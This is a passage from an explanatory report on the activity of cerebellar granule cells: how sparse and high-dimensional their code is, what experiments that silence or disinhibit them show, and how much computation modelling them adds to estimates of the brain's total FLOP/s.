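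The peaks were spread over the whole task and far fewer cells were active at any one moment, so the 85% is not a coding level. A 2018 review, *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, gives about 20% for the push and 25% for the reward phases. Those numbers look more like the original paper's shares of cells that followed movement speed or preferred some aspect of the reward than the shares of all cells that were active.

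Thirsty mice lick while they wait for water, so the anticipatory activity might have reflected licking. *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards* (Filio, Otchere and colleagues, 2026) replaced the water with stimulation, one second after each push, of either dopamine neurons or a nerve bundle whose stimulation releases dopamine. Of 3,464 granule cells in 20 mice, 22% became steadily more active before the reward and 12% steadily less active. When the group retrained nine of the mice with a two-second delay, these gradual changes stretched to match. A fixed synaptic filter of the kind Barri and colleagues modelled would produce the same time course after the same push, whatever the delay, so the stretching probably comes from the mossy fibres or from changes during training.

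Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can image most of their cerebellum. Knogler and colleagues reported in 2017 that granule cell activity in these fish is dense, organised in space and not patterned over time. Sylvester, Lee and colleagues imaged granule cells while the fish followed a moving scene with their eyes (*Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, 2017). The team also found that a significant fraction of the cells responded at any given time, but the responses were more varied than those of the neurons that send input to the cerebellum.

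More recent work disputes that granule cell activity lacks a pattern over time. In *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network*, Prat, Petrucco and colleagues (2024) showed flashes of light lasting 3, 7 or 21 seconds to zebrafish. Some granule cells stayed active throughout a flash, while activity in others rose slowly. The group took four images a second and allowed about three seconds for the indicator's response. At that speed, cells that fire seconds apart can appear to be active together.

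### What a slow indicator can hide

Earlier electrical recordings gave a very different impression of granule cells from the one given by imaging. Chadderton, Margrie and Häusser recorded from single granule cells in anaesthetised rats in 2004 and found very little firing at rest. When granule cells do fire, it is often in short bursts. Giovannucci and colleagues cite recordings from awake animals with bursts of 10 to 14 spikes at 40 to 170 a second during locomotion (a dozen spikes at 150 a second take only 80 milliseconds), and of 1 to 25 spikes at 270 to 440 a second after a touch to the whiskers.

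Calcium imaging blurs such bursts because the glow outlasts the spikes by a tenth of a second or more. In the eyeblink experiment, each image also took about 34 to 256 milliseconds. The light came on 250 milliseconds before the puff, so granule cells that fired one after another in that interval could seem to have fired together.

The share of granule cells active at once depends on when they fire within the 250 milliseconds. For a rough calculation, suppose that each responding cell fires in only one of five 50-millisecond windows, with equal numbers in each. If 64% of all granule cells respond, about 13% are active in any window. If only a fifth respond, 4% are. This assumption about timing is the most favourable to sparse activity, and it gives a range that spans Marr's limit of 5% but is well above Albus's 1%. If the cells instead fire throughout the interval, the shares stay at 64% and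 20%. Giovannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle this.

The usual calcium indicator responds weakly to single spikes, so it may miss a cell that fires only once, making activity look sparser than it is. In the cell body, calcium entering through synapses may mix with calcium from spikes, which could make activity look denser. For this reason, Lanore, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebellar granule cell axons support high dimensional representations*, imaged the parallel fibres instead.

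There is also direct evidence that fluorescence in the cell body mainly follows spikes. In *Local synaptic inhibition mediates cerebellar granule cell pattern separation and enables learned sensorimotor associations*, Fleming, Field and colleagues (2024) found many granule cells that showed no response to a sound until the group blocked their inhibition. Those cells must already have been receiving excitatory input that produced no detectable change in fluorescence.

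What the animal is doing affects the measured density at least as much as the method does. The table compares the mouse recordings.

| Recording | Cells | Behaviour | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giovannucci and colleagues | 128 cells followed for up to 12 days in three mice; groups averaging 268 in three others | Learned blink | 64% of detected cells carry a blink signal; at least a fifth of all cells |
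| Wagner and colleagues, 2017 | 561 in six mice | Pushing a handle for sugar water | 85% change their activity at some point |
| Filio and colleagues | 3,464 in 20 mice | Pushing a handle for a dopamine reward | 34% ramp up or down before the reward |
| Lanore and colleagues | 135 to 700 axons at a time, in five mice | Resting, or running and whisking | 66% more active during movement, 19% less active |
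| Fleming and colleagues | Six mice for each kind of stimulus | Hearing a tone or feeling a puff, without moving | 5.2% respond to a given tone, 1.1% to a given puff |

Fleming and colleagues discarded every trial in which the mouse moved its body, so their figures describe the response to one isolated stimulus. They suggest that the dense activity in other experiments may come from several sparse groups of cells, one for each movement and sensation in the task. In their own mice, whisking activated largely different cells from those that responded to tones and puffs, which supports this idea. Dense activity during a smooth movement might be useful, given Xie and colleagues' calculations of the best coding level for such tasks.

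The same experiment weakens the argument that the code is sparse in time. A Purkinje cell can learn a delay only from granule cells that fire at about the same moment in every trial. During a one-second tone, the start of the response varied by less than 100 milliseconds in just 17.6% of the cells, and by hundreds of milliseconds in most of the others. Missed spikes could account for some of this variation, and cells that responded early were more consistent. But for intervals approaching a second, few granule cells seem to fire with precise timing.

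### How many independent signals the layer carries

Granule cells could separate patterns even if their activity were dense. If a different random half of them were active at every moment, the code would be dense but would still vary in an enormous number of ways. The dimensionality of the activity a Purkinje cell receives matters more than its density.

Lanore and colleagues estimated this dimensionality in Crus I of mice free to rest, run or whisk on a wheel. They imaged several strips of the molecular layer at different depths, across the path of the parallel fibres. Each parallel fibre has a row of small swellings. The group assigned swellings to the same axon if they lay on one line and their activity was closely correlated. They could therefore have counted two axons with the same signal as one, which would hide redundancy. However, the average spacing between swellings on the same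 presumed axon, 5.5 micrometres, was similar to the spacing in fixed tissue.

Noise can inflate the estimate, because each axon's recording has its own noise, and each independent source of noise adds a direction in which the population varies. An ordinary analysis of 300 axons would therefore find up to 300 dimensions even if the axons shared only one signal. *Cross-validation* reduces this problem by finding the main axes of the activity in one part of the data, then testing how much of the variation in the rest they explain. Axes that reflect shared signals improve the prediction and axes that reflect noise worsen it, so the explained variance rises to a peak and then falls as the analysis adds axes. The number of axes at the peak is the estimate.

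For 300 axons, the peak came at an average of 21.6 dimensions, which together explained 34% of the variance. The first dimension, which mainly followed the change between rest and movement, explained only 10%. The estimate of 21.6 is a lower bound because it leaves out any shared signal too weak to stand out from the noise.

Two further results fit a distributed, varied code. First, the best prediction of the whiskers' position required about 225 axons, far more than it would if a few cells carried the signal and the rest duplicated it. Second, the directions in which activity varied during rest were almost perpendicular to those during movement. The angle between them was about 80 degrees, compared with 29 degrees between random halves of the data. A Purkinje cell could therefore change its response to one state with little effect on its response to the other.

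Albus also predicted that neighbouring parallel fibres would not fire together. In these recordings, the correlation between two axons did not depend on the distance between them, except for a slight increase within 2 micrometres, probably because swellings on one axon were counted as two axons. The 2018 review describes an anatomical model by Gilmer and Person that predicts dense and clustered granule cell activity. The recordings and the model can both be right, since parallel fibres that run side by side may come from granule cells that lie far apart.

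The best evidence against expansion comes from Wagner's group, which had reported in 2019 that granule cells share much of their activity with the cerebral cortex. In *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues (2026) simultaneously imaged granule cells and cortical neurons that project to the pontine nuclei in nine mice. The mice learned to push a handle and, on other days, to run along a virtual track. Both actions led to a drink of water one second later.

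If the granule cell layer expanded the cortical signals, its activity should have had the higher dimensionality. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues used the measure *d* that Xie and colleagues also use, and found little difference:

| Task | Cortical neurons | Granule cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the handle | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Running on the virtual track | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Most granule cells and most cortical cells were active in a consistent way in both tasks. Within each task, granule cell activity also followed nearly the same path as cortical activity.

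Between the two tasks, however, granule cell activity changed more than cortical activity did. The time course of a typical cortical neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.58 between the tasks, compared with 0.23 for granule cells. This difference was not due to comparing different days, because the two cell types were equally stable when the mice repeated one task. A decoder trained to tell waiting from drinking in one task was right 90% of the time in the other task when it used cortical activity, and 68% of the time when it used granule cell activity. Guessing would give 50%. Granule cell activity tended to differ most between the tasks in mice that had mastered both.

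Granule cell activity was thus similar at similar moments within a task, but differed between tasks even when the moments were similar. In the group's simulations, a network with this property learned quickly and forgot little of one task while learning the other. A network that expanded its inputs sparsely learned much more slowly, because the task was to predict smooth movement. But the group programmed the separation between tasks into the simulated granule cells, so the simulation does not show how real cells with four inputs produce it. Changes in gain that depend on the context are one possibility.

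An estimate of four or five dimensions seems to contradict Lanore's figure of more than 20, but the two are compatible. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues averaged activity over many trials of a repetitive task, which removes whatever differs from one trial to the next. Lanore and colleagues recorded spontaneous behaviour and did not average. The measures differ as well. Suppose a population varies in 20 independent directions, of which one accounts for half of the variance and the other 19 share the rest equally. Counting directions gives 20, but the formula for *d* gives

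1 / (0.5² + 19 × 0.0263²) = 3.8

because it gives most weight to the largest direction.

Many granule cells look alike within either of Wagner's two tasks, but the order in which cells peaked differed between the tasks. If a simulation used a single unit to replace a group of cells that looked alike in the first task, that unit would often be wrong in the second. Cells are redundant only if they stay alike in everything the animal does, and experiments with one or two tasks cannot identify such cells.

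A direct test of expansion recoding has to compare granule cells with the mossy fibres that drive them, since the cortical neurons are two steps away and are only one source of input. *Cerebellar expansion recoding during a mouse forelimb reaching task*, a 2026 conference abstract from a group at University College London, describes simultaneous recordings of mossy fibres and parallel fibres in lobule 4/5 of mice that reach to one or three places for water. The preliminary results are consistent with sparser and less correlated activity in the parallel fibres, as the classical theory predicts. The abstract gives no figures, and the group was still analysing whether dimensionality rises. Activity in either set of fibres was enough to identify the mouse's target, so recoding was not necessary to distinguish those targets.

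### Removing the inhibition of granule cells

Recordings can show what patterns the granule cell layer produces, but learning might not depend on those patterns. To test whether it does, Fleming and colleagues changed the patterns with a modified drug that blocked inhibitory receptors on granule cells. They gave granule cells an artificial protein that captures the drug, so it had almost no effect on other cells. The table shows the drug's effects on responses in Crus I.

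| Measure | Before | With inhibition blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Granule cells that respond to a given tone | 5.2% | 13.1% |
| Granule cells that respond to a given puff | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Overlap between the groups that respond to different tones | 53% | 90% |
| Overlap between the groups that respond to different puffs | 6% | 16% |

Some of the extra overlap is unavoidable when more cells respond, but the overlap made the sounds harder to tell apart. In the mouse with the most data, a decoder that read about 320 granule cells identified the pitch and loudness of a tone better than chance before the drug and worse than chance afterwards.

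The group also presented a tone and a puff together. Of 1,162 granule cells, 42% responded to the combination but to neither stimulus alone, as Marr's codon detectors should. When a drug blocked inhibition, such cells began to respond to the single stimuli, so their threshold had depended on inhibition. Another 31% responded less to the combination than to the puff alone, and the drug removed this suppression. Only some tones suppressed a given cell's response to the puff. Inhibition can therefore be more selective than Marr and Albus proposed when they gave Golgi cells the role of controlling how many granule cells are active overall.

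To test behaviour, the group trained mice to blink at a 5-kilohertz tone, then also played them a 10-kilohertz tone that had never been followed by a puff. After an infusion of saline or an inactive form of the drug, five trained mice blinked more often at the familiar tone than at the new one. After the active drug, they blinked less at the familiar tone, and the difference between the tones was no longer significant (*p* = 0.19). The timing and shape of the remaining blinks did not change noticeably.

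The mice did not respond more to the unfamiliar tone, although one would expect them to if the two tones had simply become harder to distinguish. Fleming and colleagues propose that the familiar tone now excited many granule cells that had been silent during training. Training had not adjusted the Purkinje cells' responses to those cells, so this extra activity, together with a general rise in spontaneous firing, would have diluted the learned signal. If so, a learned response depends on the granule cell pattern staying as it was during training. The mice had finished learning before they received the drug, so the experiment does not show whether they could have learned without inhibition. The drug also affected a deeper region than the one the group imaged.

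### Weakening the input or the output

*GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation* (Kita, Albergaria and colleagues, 2021) reports on mice that lack the gene for GluA4, a component of the AMPA receptors through which mossy fibres excite granule cells. The average current from one mossy fibre fell by about 80%, from 76 to 13 picoamperes. Spiking fell by only about half, because weaker tonic inhibition and larger currents through NMDA receptors partly compensated. The granule cells' first spikes also came later.

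These mice walked almost normally, though they tended to be slower and lifted their paws slightly too high. Cameras tracked each paw in three dimensions and showed that stride length and limb coordination matched those of normal mice. But the mutants did not learn to blink at a light over ten training sessions, while their normal littermates learned steadily. Another set of mutants also failed to learn when a whisker vibration replaced the light. All the mutants still blinked normally at the air puff.

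When Kita and colleagues put the measured changes into the network model of Cayco-Gajic and colleagues, the granule cell code stayed as sparse as before, but its patterns spread over a smaller range and a perceptron learned more slowly from them. The perceptron still learned faster from the granule cells than from the mossy fibres only when many mossy fibres were active and strongly correlated. This could explain the difference in behaviour, since walking activates mossy fibres widely and a flash of light probably does not.

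The evidence that pattern separation was the problem comes only from this model. A simpler possibility is that too little of the signal from the light or the whiskers reached the Purkinje cells. The mutation also affected the whole body from the start of life, so it may have had effects elsewhere or led to compensation during development.

An earlier experiment reduced the granule cells' output but left their input intact. In *Silencing the Majority of Cerebellar Granule Cells Uncovers Their Essential Role*, Galliano, Gao and colleagues (2013) deleted a calcium channel that most granule cells need to release their transmitter. The signal from granule cells to Purkinje cells fell by about 75%, according to a later simulation study, *Modeled changes of cerebellar activity in mutant mice are predictive of their learning impairments*. The mice's basic motor performance was intact, but they did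 poorly at demanding forms of motor learning and at retaining what they had learned.

One task the mutants failed involves the reflex that turns the eyes against the movement of the head to keep the view steady. If the surroundings always move in the same direction as the head but further, the eyes have to turn with the head instead. Normal mice gradually reverse the reflex, but the mutants could not. However, the deletion had also impaired lasting changes at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, where Marr and Albus proposed that learning happens. The simulation reproduced the failure with both defects present, so it does not separate their effects. Kita's mutants also failed to learn, even though their transmission from parallel fibres to Purkinje cells was normal.

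*Granule cells control recovery from classical conditioned fear responses in the zebrafish cerebellum* reports a similar result. A toxin silenced about half of the granule cells in the main part of the cerebellum. The larvae swam normally, but their learned fear responses lasted longer than usual.

The normal walking and swimming fit both the idea that most granule cells are spare copies and Marr's theory, in which they are not. If the cells all carried the same signal with independent noise, losing three-quarters of them would only double the noise in the average, and movement might hardly suffer. Marr's theory also predicts that simple behaviour survives. Suppose a Purkinje cell keeps 50,000 of its 200,000 granule cells and still needs 500 of them for each pattern. By Marr's formula, it can then store about 120 patterns instead of 480. That could be enough for walking on a flat surface,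 which an adult mouse has practised all its life and which also relies on circuits outside the cerebellum.

In three different experiments, losing granule cells or their spikes impaired learning or memory but not ordinary movement. This suggests that the missing cells or spikes had carried something useful, because if most granule cells were copies, the remaining ones should have supported new learning nearly as well as old habits. None of the experiments removed cells without side effects, so they cannot show how many granule cells a given task requires. Certain mutant mice that lack most of their granule cells have severe motor problems, so some movement does depend on these cells.

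How many granule cells are redundant therefore depends on what the animal has to do. A simulation might need only a fraction of the granule cells to reproduce walking alone, but it would probably need many more to learn as an animal does.

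## What multiplier the evidence supports, and how much it changes brain estimates

The largest estimates of what a single neuron can compute are for *pyramidal cells*, the cerebral cortex's main excitatory neurons, which have long, branching dendrites and thousands of synapses. Some whole-brain estimates apply these figures to every neuron, even though most neurons are granule cells with only a few inputs each.

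### Where the large multipliers come from

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one pyramidal cell. They sent random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained networks to predict its voltage and its output spikes to the millisecond. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reports that the network needed five to eight layers for an accurate match. Much of this depth was due to NMDA receptors. When the group removed them from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

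Joseph Carlsmith worked out the cost of such a network in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number per second. According to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the seven-layer version has 1,278 synaptic inputs and 128 units per layer, and each unit looks back over 35 time steps. For every millisecond of activity it needs

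first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications, each with an addition

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

This comes to about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A point neuron with the same 1,278 inputs needs about 2,600 operations per millisecond, so the multiplier for this pyramidal cell is about 7,000.

The first layer accounts for more than 60% of the computation, and its share is proportional to the number of inputs. A first layer of the same width with four inputs would need only 18,000 multiplications. Much of the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is therefore due to the modeled cell's number of synapses, and that part cannot apply to a granule cell, whatever happens inside it.

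The multiplier of 7,000 is also an upper limit for the pyramidal cell because, as Beniaguev's group acknowledged, a smaller network might work equally well. It also reflects a demanding standard of accuracy. In a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, and a single-layer network explained 82%. If 82% were accurate enough, the multiplier would be near 1.

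### A complexity score for cortical neurons

In 2026, Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London, published a way to compare neurons called the *Functional Complexity Index*, or FCI. They trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate detailed models of 24 pyramidal cells, 12 from humans and 12 from rats. The index measures how far the network falls short:

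FCI = log₁₀[1000 × (1 − AUC)] / log₁₀[1000 × (1 − 0.9)]

The AUC measures how well the network predicts spikes. It is the probability that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random moment when the cell fired than to a random moment when it did not. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The denominator equals 2, so the FCI is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

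The group released its trained networks online, and Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs* lists the scores. They average 0.22 for the rat cells (range 0.19 to 0.25) and 0.38 for the human cells (range 0.31 to 0.43). These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.997 and 0.994, so the network fell short of a perfect AUC by about twice as much for a typical human cell as for a typical rat cell.

The index measures only how well a network of fixed size imitated each cell. That network used the same amount of computation per input for every cell, so this result does not mean that a human cell takes twice as much computation. AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, the university's press release, treats a neuron that is harder to imitate as computationally more powerful. But something can be hard to imitate without being able to do useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane,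 which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot perform a supercomputer's computations.

None of the 24 cells with published scores is a granule cell, but the explanation for the human scores suggests that a granule cell would score low. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a 2025 preprint of the same study, attributes the difference between the species mainly to the membrane area and branching of the dendrites, and to the density and non-linearity of NMDA receptors. Granule cells have NMDA receptors, but their dendrites are short and hardly branch.

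### An upper bound from four inputs

The 16-row table described earlier can replace a granule cell only if its inputs are simply on or off and its past does not matter. Inputs with graded strengths need arithmetic, and Carlsmith offers a simple way to count it, at 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each *nonlinearity*, such as a threshold or a smooth curve that levels off. A point neuron with four inputs then needs

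4 + 10 = 14 FLOPs

If every dendrite also applies a nonlinearity of its own before the cell body adds the results, the cell needs

4 × (1 + 10) + 4 + 10 = 58 FLOPs

The ratio is about 4. This is close to the most that dendrites could add in a model without memory, because a dendritic tree cannot have more points where inputs combine than it has inputs. Dario Amodei suggested this argument to Carlsmith, who used it to cap the increase for a neuron with many inputs at about 11 times. The cap is lower for a granule cell because the point neuron it is compared with already uses most of its 14 FLOPs for one nonlinearity.

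Ten FLOPs is a generous estimate for a threshold. At 1 FLOP per threshold, the two totals would be 5 and 13, a ratio of 2.6. The granule cell's compactness also makes its dendrites unlikely to act separately, so a factor of 4 is an upper limit rather than a best guess.

If a granule cell's output also depends on past input, the lookup table that describes it grows quickly. A table covering two time steps needs 2⁸, or 256, rows, while five time steps need about a million and ten about a trillion. A cell with few inputs therefore does not necessarily compute a simple function. Carlsmith makes a similar point with factoring. Splitting a number of about 800 bits into its two prime factors took some 900 years of processor time.

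However, a granule cell's memory seems to consist of a few slow processes that a model can track with a few variables. The earlier count for such processes was 60 to 200 operations per time step. That is 7 to 22 times the 9 operations for a point neuron, and 4 to 14 times Carlsmith's 14 FLOPs.

Learning alone need not add much computation. Carlsmith cites 3 to 5 FLOPs per synapse per update for a simple learning rule that changes the weight according to activity on both sides of the synapse. Four synapses would need 12 to 20 FLOPs, which roughly doubles the computation of the 14-FLOP neuron if the weights change at every time step. Real synapses change far less often, though a model may need more frequent updates to track the calcium that triggers these changes.

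A model of a granule cell would need about 63,000 operations per time step to reach the pyramidal cell's multiplier of 7,000. At two to six operations per variable, the model would have between 10,000 and 30,000 variables for a cell with four excitatory inputs. A cell contains enough molecules for such a model, but the recordings in earlier sections give no sign that a granule cell's spikes depend on so many separate quantities.

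### How often the model updates

Converting compute per time step into compute per second requires choosing how often to update the model. This choice affects the estimate more than anything the dendrites might do. The table gives the compute required for 60 billion granule cells under several methods.

| Method | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 60 billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per incoming spike, one spike a second on each input | 4 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
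| The same, with eight spikes a second | 32 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| Voltage and threshold calculated at each incoming spike, eight a second | about 400 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| Integrate-and-fire model, updated every millisecond | 5,000 to 13,000 | 3 to 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nonlinearity on every dendrite, updated every millisecond | 58,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Detailed synapses, long-term change and phasic inhibition, updated every millisecond | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
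| Hodgkin-Huxley model, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

Carlsmith took the FLOP counts for the integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin-Huxley models from a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, without checking them. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has separate equations for the main ion channels and needs 120 FLOPs for each 0.1-millisecond step.

Giving every dendrite a nonlinearity multiplies the compute for a 14-FLOP neuron by 4. Updating that neuron every millisecond, instead of counting one addition per spike at one spike a second, multiplies the compute by 3,500. This comparison is slightly unfair because the first row leaves out the decision to fire. If the cell checks its threshold after every incoming spike, at 10 FLOPs per check, that row's total rises from 2.4 × 10¹¹ to 2.6 × 10¹², still about 300 times lower than with millisecond updates.

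One spike a second is also low for mossy fibres. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second as an average for the whole brain, mainly because spikes consume a lot of energy. Models of the cerebellum usually use higher rates for mossy fibres, such as 8 spikes a second at rest, or 20 to 200 in Barri and colleagues' model of timing.

A model that updates only when an input arrives can be as precise as one that updates at fixed intervals. In the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage decays towards rest along a known curve between inputs. When a spike arrives, a program can calculate how far the voltage has decayed, add the new input and check the threshold. Each update takes about 13 FLOPs if the decay counts as one nonlinearity, and this method gives the exact voltage at any moment. With four inputs at 8 spikes a second each, it takes about 400 FLOP/s per cell, compared with 5,000 or more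 for updates every millisecond.

Updating the model only when a spike arrives saves less computation when the inputs fire often. If all four mossy fibres fire 200 times a second, the cell receives 800 spikes a second, and the program saves almost nothing over updating every millisecond. Slow currents also complicate this method, because the voltage may then cross the threshold between two inputs. But most of the computation that a millisecond model does while the cell is at rest comes from how the program is written, and is not evidence that the granule cell is complicated.

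### Simulating a cerebellum of human size

In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) simulated 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many neurons as the human cerebellum has. They used all 82,944 processors of the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer, and ran the model in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. One second of cerebellar activity took 578 seconds to compute.

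The K computer could perform at most 11.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It took 578 seconds to simulate one second, during which it could have performed up to 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or almost 100 million per neuron. The neuron equations, at 5 to 13 FLOPs per step, account for only 3 to 9 × 10¹⁵ of these. Calculating the synapses adds more, but much of the gap probably comes from moving data, because processors in large simulations spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. The simulation's running time is therefore a poor guide to how much arithmetic is needed to simulate a granule cell.

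The model's granule cells were simple. According to the published settings, each had about four mossy fibre inputs and ten Golgi cell inputs, and its synapses did not weaken with repeated use. When the mossy fibres fired at 8 spikes a second, the granule cells averaged 1.9 spikes a second, which matches the highest of three values from recordings in rodents. The Golgi cells averaged 0.1 spikes a second, whereas real ones fire at 2 to 25.

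Yamaura and colleagues also tested the model on the *optokinetic response*, a reflex that turns the eyes to follow a moving scene. The Purkinje cells' firing rates rose and fell over a range similar to that recorded in animals, so point neurons were enough to produce plausible activity during a simple reflex. But the simulator could not change synaptic strengths, so the model could not learn, and the strongest case for more elaborate granule cells involves learning.

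The simulation also had far fewer synapses than the human cerebellum. Its settings imply about 4,000 parallel fibre inputs per Purkinje cell, compared with 500,000 to 1 million in a person. It had about three times as many Purkinje cells as a human cerebellum, but at least 40 times fewer of these synapses in total. Granule cells make up nearly all the neurons in such a simulation, but a model with realistic Purkinje cells would use far more of its computation on the inputs to those cells.

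Smaller models have run much faster. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) simulated more than a million neurons in real time on four graphics processors, with a time step of 1 millisecond. At that ratio, 68 billion neurons would need up to about 270,000 such processors. *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* describes a later model that also runs in real time and can grow as long as processors are available. The K computer's software can also run on its successor, Fugaku.

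Models with realistic ion channels need shorter time steps. *Cellular-resolution mapping uncovers spatial adaptive filtering at the rat cerebellum input stage* describes a simulation of the granule cell layer with about 400,000 neurons and 2 million synapses, updated every 0.025 milliseconds. At 40 updates per millisecond, the simulation would need 40 times as many FLOPs as one with millisecond steps, even if each update took no more FLOPs than in a simple model.

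### Counting each parallel fibre synapse once

An estimate counts the same 14 to 28 trillion synapses twice if it includes both the few hundred output synapses of each granule cell and all the inputs to each Purkinje cell.

At one spike a second and 1 FLOP per spike, counting synapses a second time adds 1.4 to 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 60 to 120 times the compute for all the mossy fibre inputs to granule cells at the same rate. This error is therefore much larger than any plausible error in the granule cell's own multiplier. Counting each synapse only at the cell that receives it avoids the double count.

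### What happens to whole-brain totals

As an illustration of how large an estimate based on pyramidal cells can get, Carlsmith multiplies the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of Beniaguev's network by 10¹¹ neurons, which gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. But only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Counting only these gives 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about a sixth as much. This is still generous, since it treats every cortical neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell.

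Granule cells add almost nothing to the lower total. If each takes as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, 60 billion of them need 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 0.02% of the cortical figure. Even if a granule cell had the same multiplier as the pyramidal cell, about 7,000, the layer would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1%. The sixfold reduction therefore depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on what happens inside a granule cell.

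Purkinje cells could offset some of this reduction. If the computation needed for a network to imitate a neuron rises in proportion to the neuron's number of synapses, the 14 to 28 trillion synapses on Purkinje cells would add 13% to 25% to the computation needed for the cortex, which has about 110 trillion synapses. The original total would then be too high by a factor of about five instead of six. The same reasoning does not apply to granule cells, because they have only 240 billion synapses from mossy fibres.

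Carlsmith gives the total of 2 × 10²¹ little weight. In that report's judgement, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. How much the granule cell matters to a lower estimate depends on whether the estimate counts synapses or neurons:

| Basis of the estimate | Total (FLOP/s) | Share from granule cells | Total with a granule cell multiplier of 20 |
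|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse, one spike a second | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 1.85 × 10¹⁴ |
| 13 FLOPs per neuron every millisecond | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 60% | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cortical neuron, 13 FLOPs per granule cell every millisecond | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | almost 0 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |

The first row uses AI Impacts' lower total for the brain's synapses, and the second uses 10¹¹ neurons. Estimates that count synapses need no correction for granule cells, because the total already reflects how few inputs they have. The granule cell's multiplier matters much only in estimates that count computation for every neuron at every time step, where raising it from 1 to 20 makes the total 12 times larger.

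Ray Kurzweil's 2005 extrapolation belongs to the second kind. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil started from a University of Texas simulation of a cerebellar region with 10,000 neurons. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations a second, or about 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

The per-neuron figure is plausible for granule cells, since it falls within the 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s that an integrate-and-fire model requires. Applying it to the cortex is harder to justify. Simulating a cortical neuron with 7,000 synapses takes about 7,000 FLOP/s just to add its inputs if each synapse receives one spike a second, and 7 million if the program updates every synapse each millisecond. Sixteen billion such neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by the first method and 10¹⁷ by the second. Kurzweil's total could therefore be about right or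 far too low, and the cerebellar simulation does not settle which.

In a 2015 blog post, the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated a much higher total for the brain, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, nearly all of it in the cerebellum. He based this on comparing each neuron with a small *convolutional network*, which slides a set of weights called a filter across its inputs.

The post gives an average of 25,000 synapses per cerebellar neuron. This cannot be right, because the cerebellum has three-quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons and would then have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ synapses, 160 times the post's total for the whole brain. Elsewhere the post gives a granule cell about four dendrites and 15 synaptic contacts, since each mossy fibre makes three or four contacts with the claw at the end of a dendrite. It also gives 100 million Purkinje cells 100,000 synapses each. These figures imply an average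 of about 170 synapses per cerebellar neuron.

The post's total may be so large because of Purkinje cells rather than the mistaken average. The post assigns a granule cell a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 weights, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps, and a Purkinje cell one of 10 × 1,000 × 5. If the number of multiplications a cell needs is the size of its filter times the number of its inputs over those five steps, a granule cell needs 4,500 and a Purkinje cell 25 billion. With the post's numbers of cells, Purkinje cells would account for about 10,000 times as much computation as granule cells. Correcting the granule cell estimate would then barely change the total, which depends on whether a Purkinje cell applies 50,000 weights to every input.

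Press coverage of the 2026 study also generalized from cortical neurons to all neurons. The Nautilus article *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026) describes the complexity of a single human cortical neuron and then suggests multiplying it by 86 billion. The line is a joke about solving word puzzles, not an estimate in FLOP/s, but taking it literally would overcount cortical neurons by a factor of more than five. Aizenbud and colleagues' scores apply to pyramidal cells, and the university's press release also limits its claims to the cortex.

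### The cases for one, for a few and for less than one

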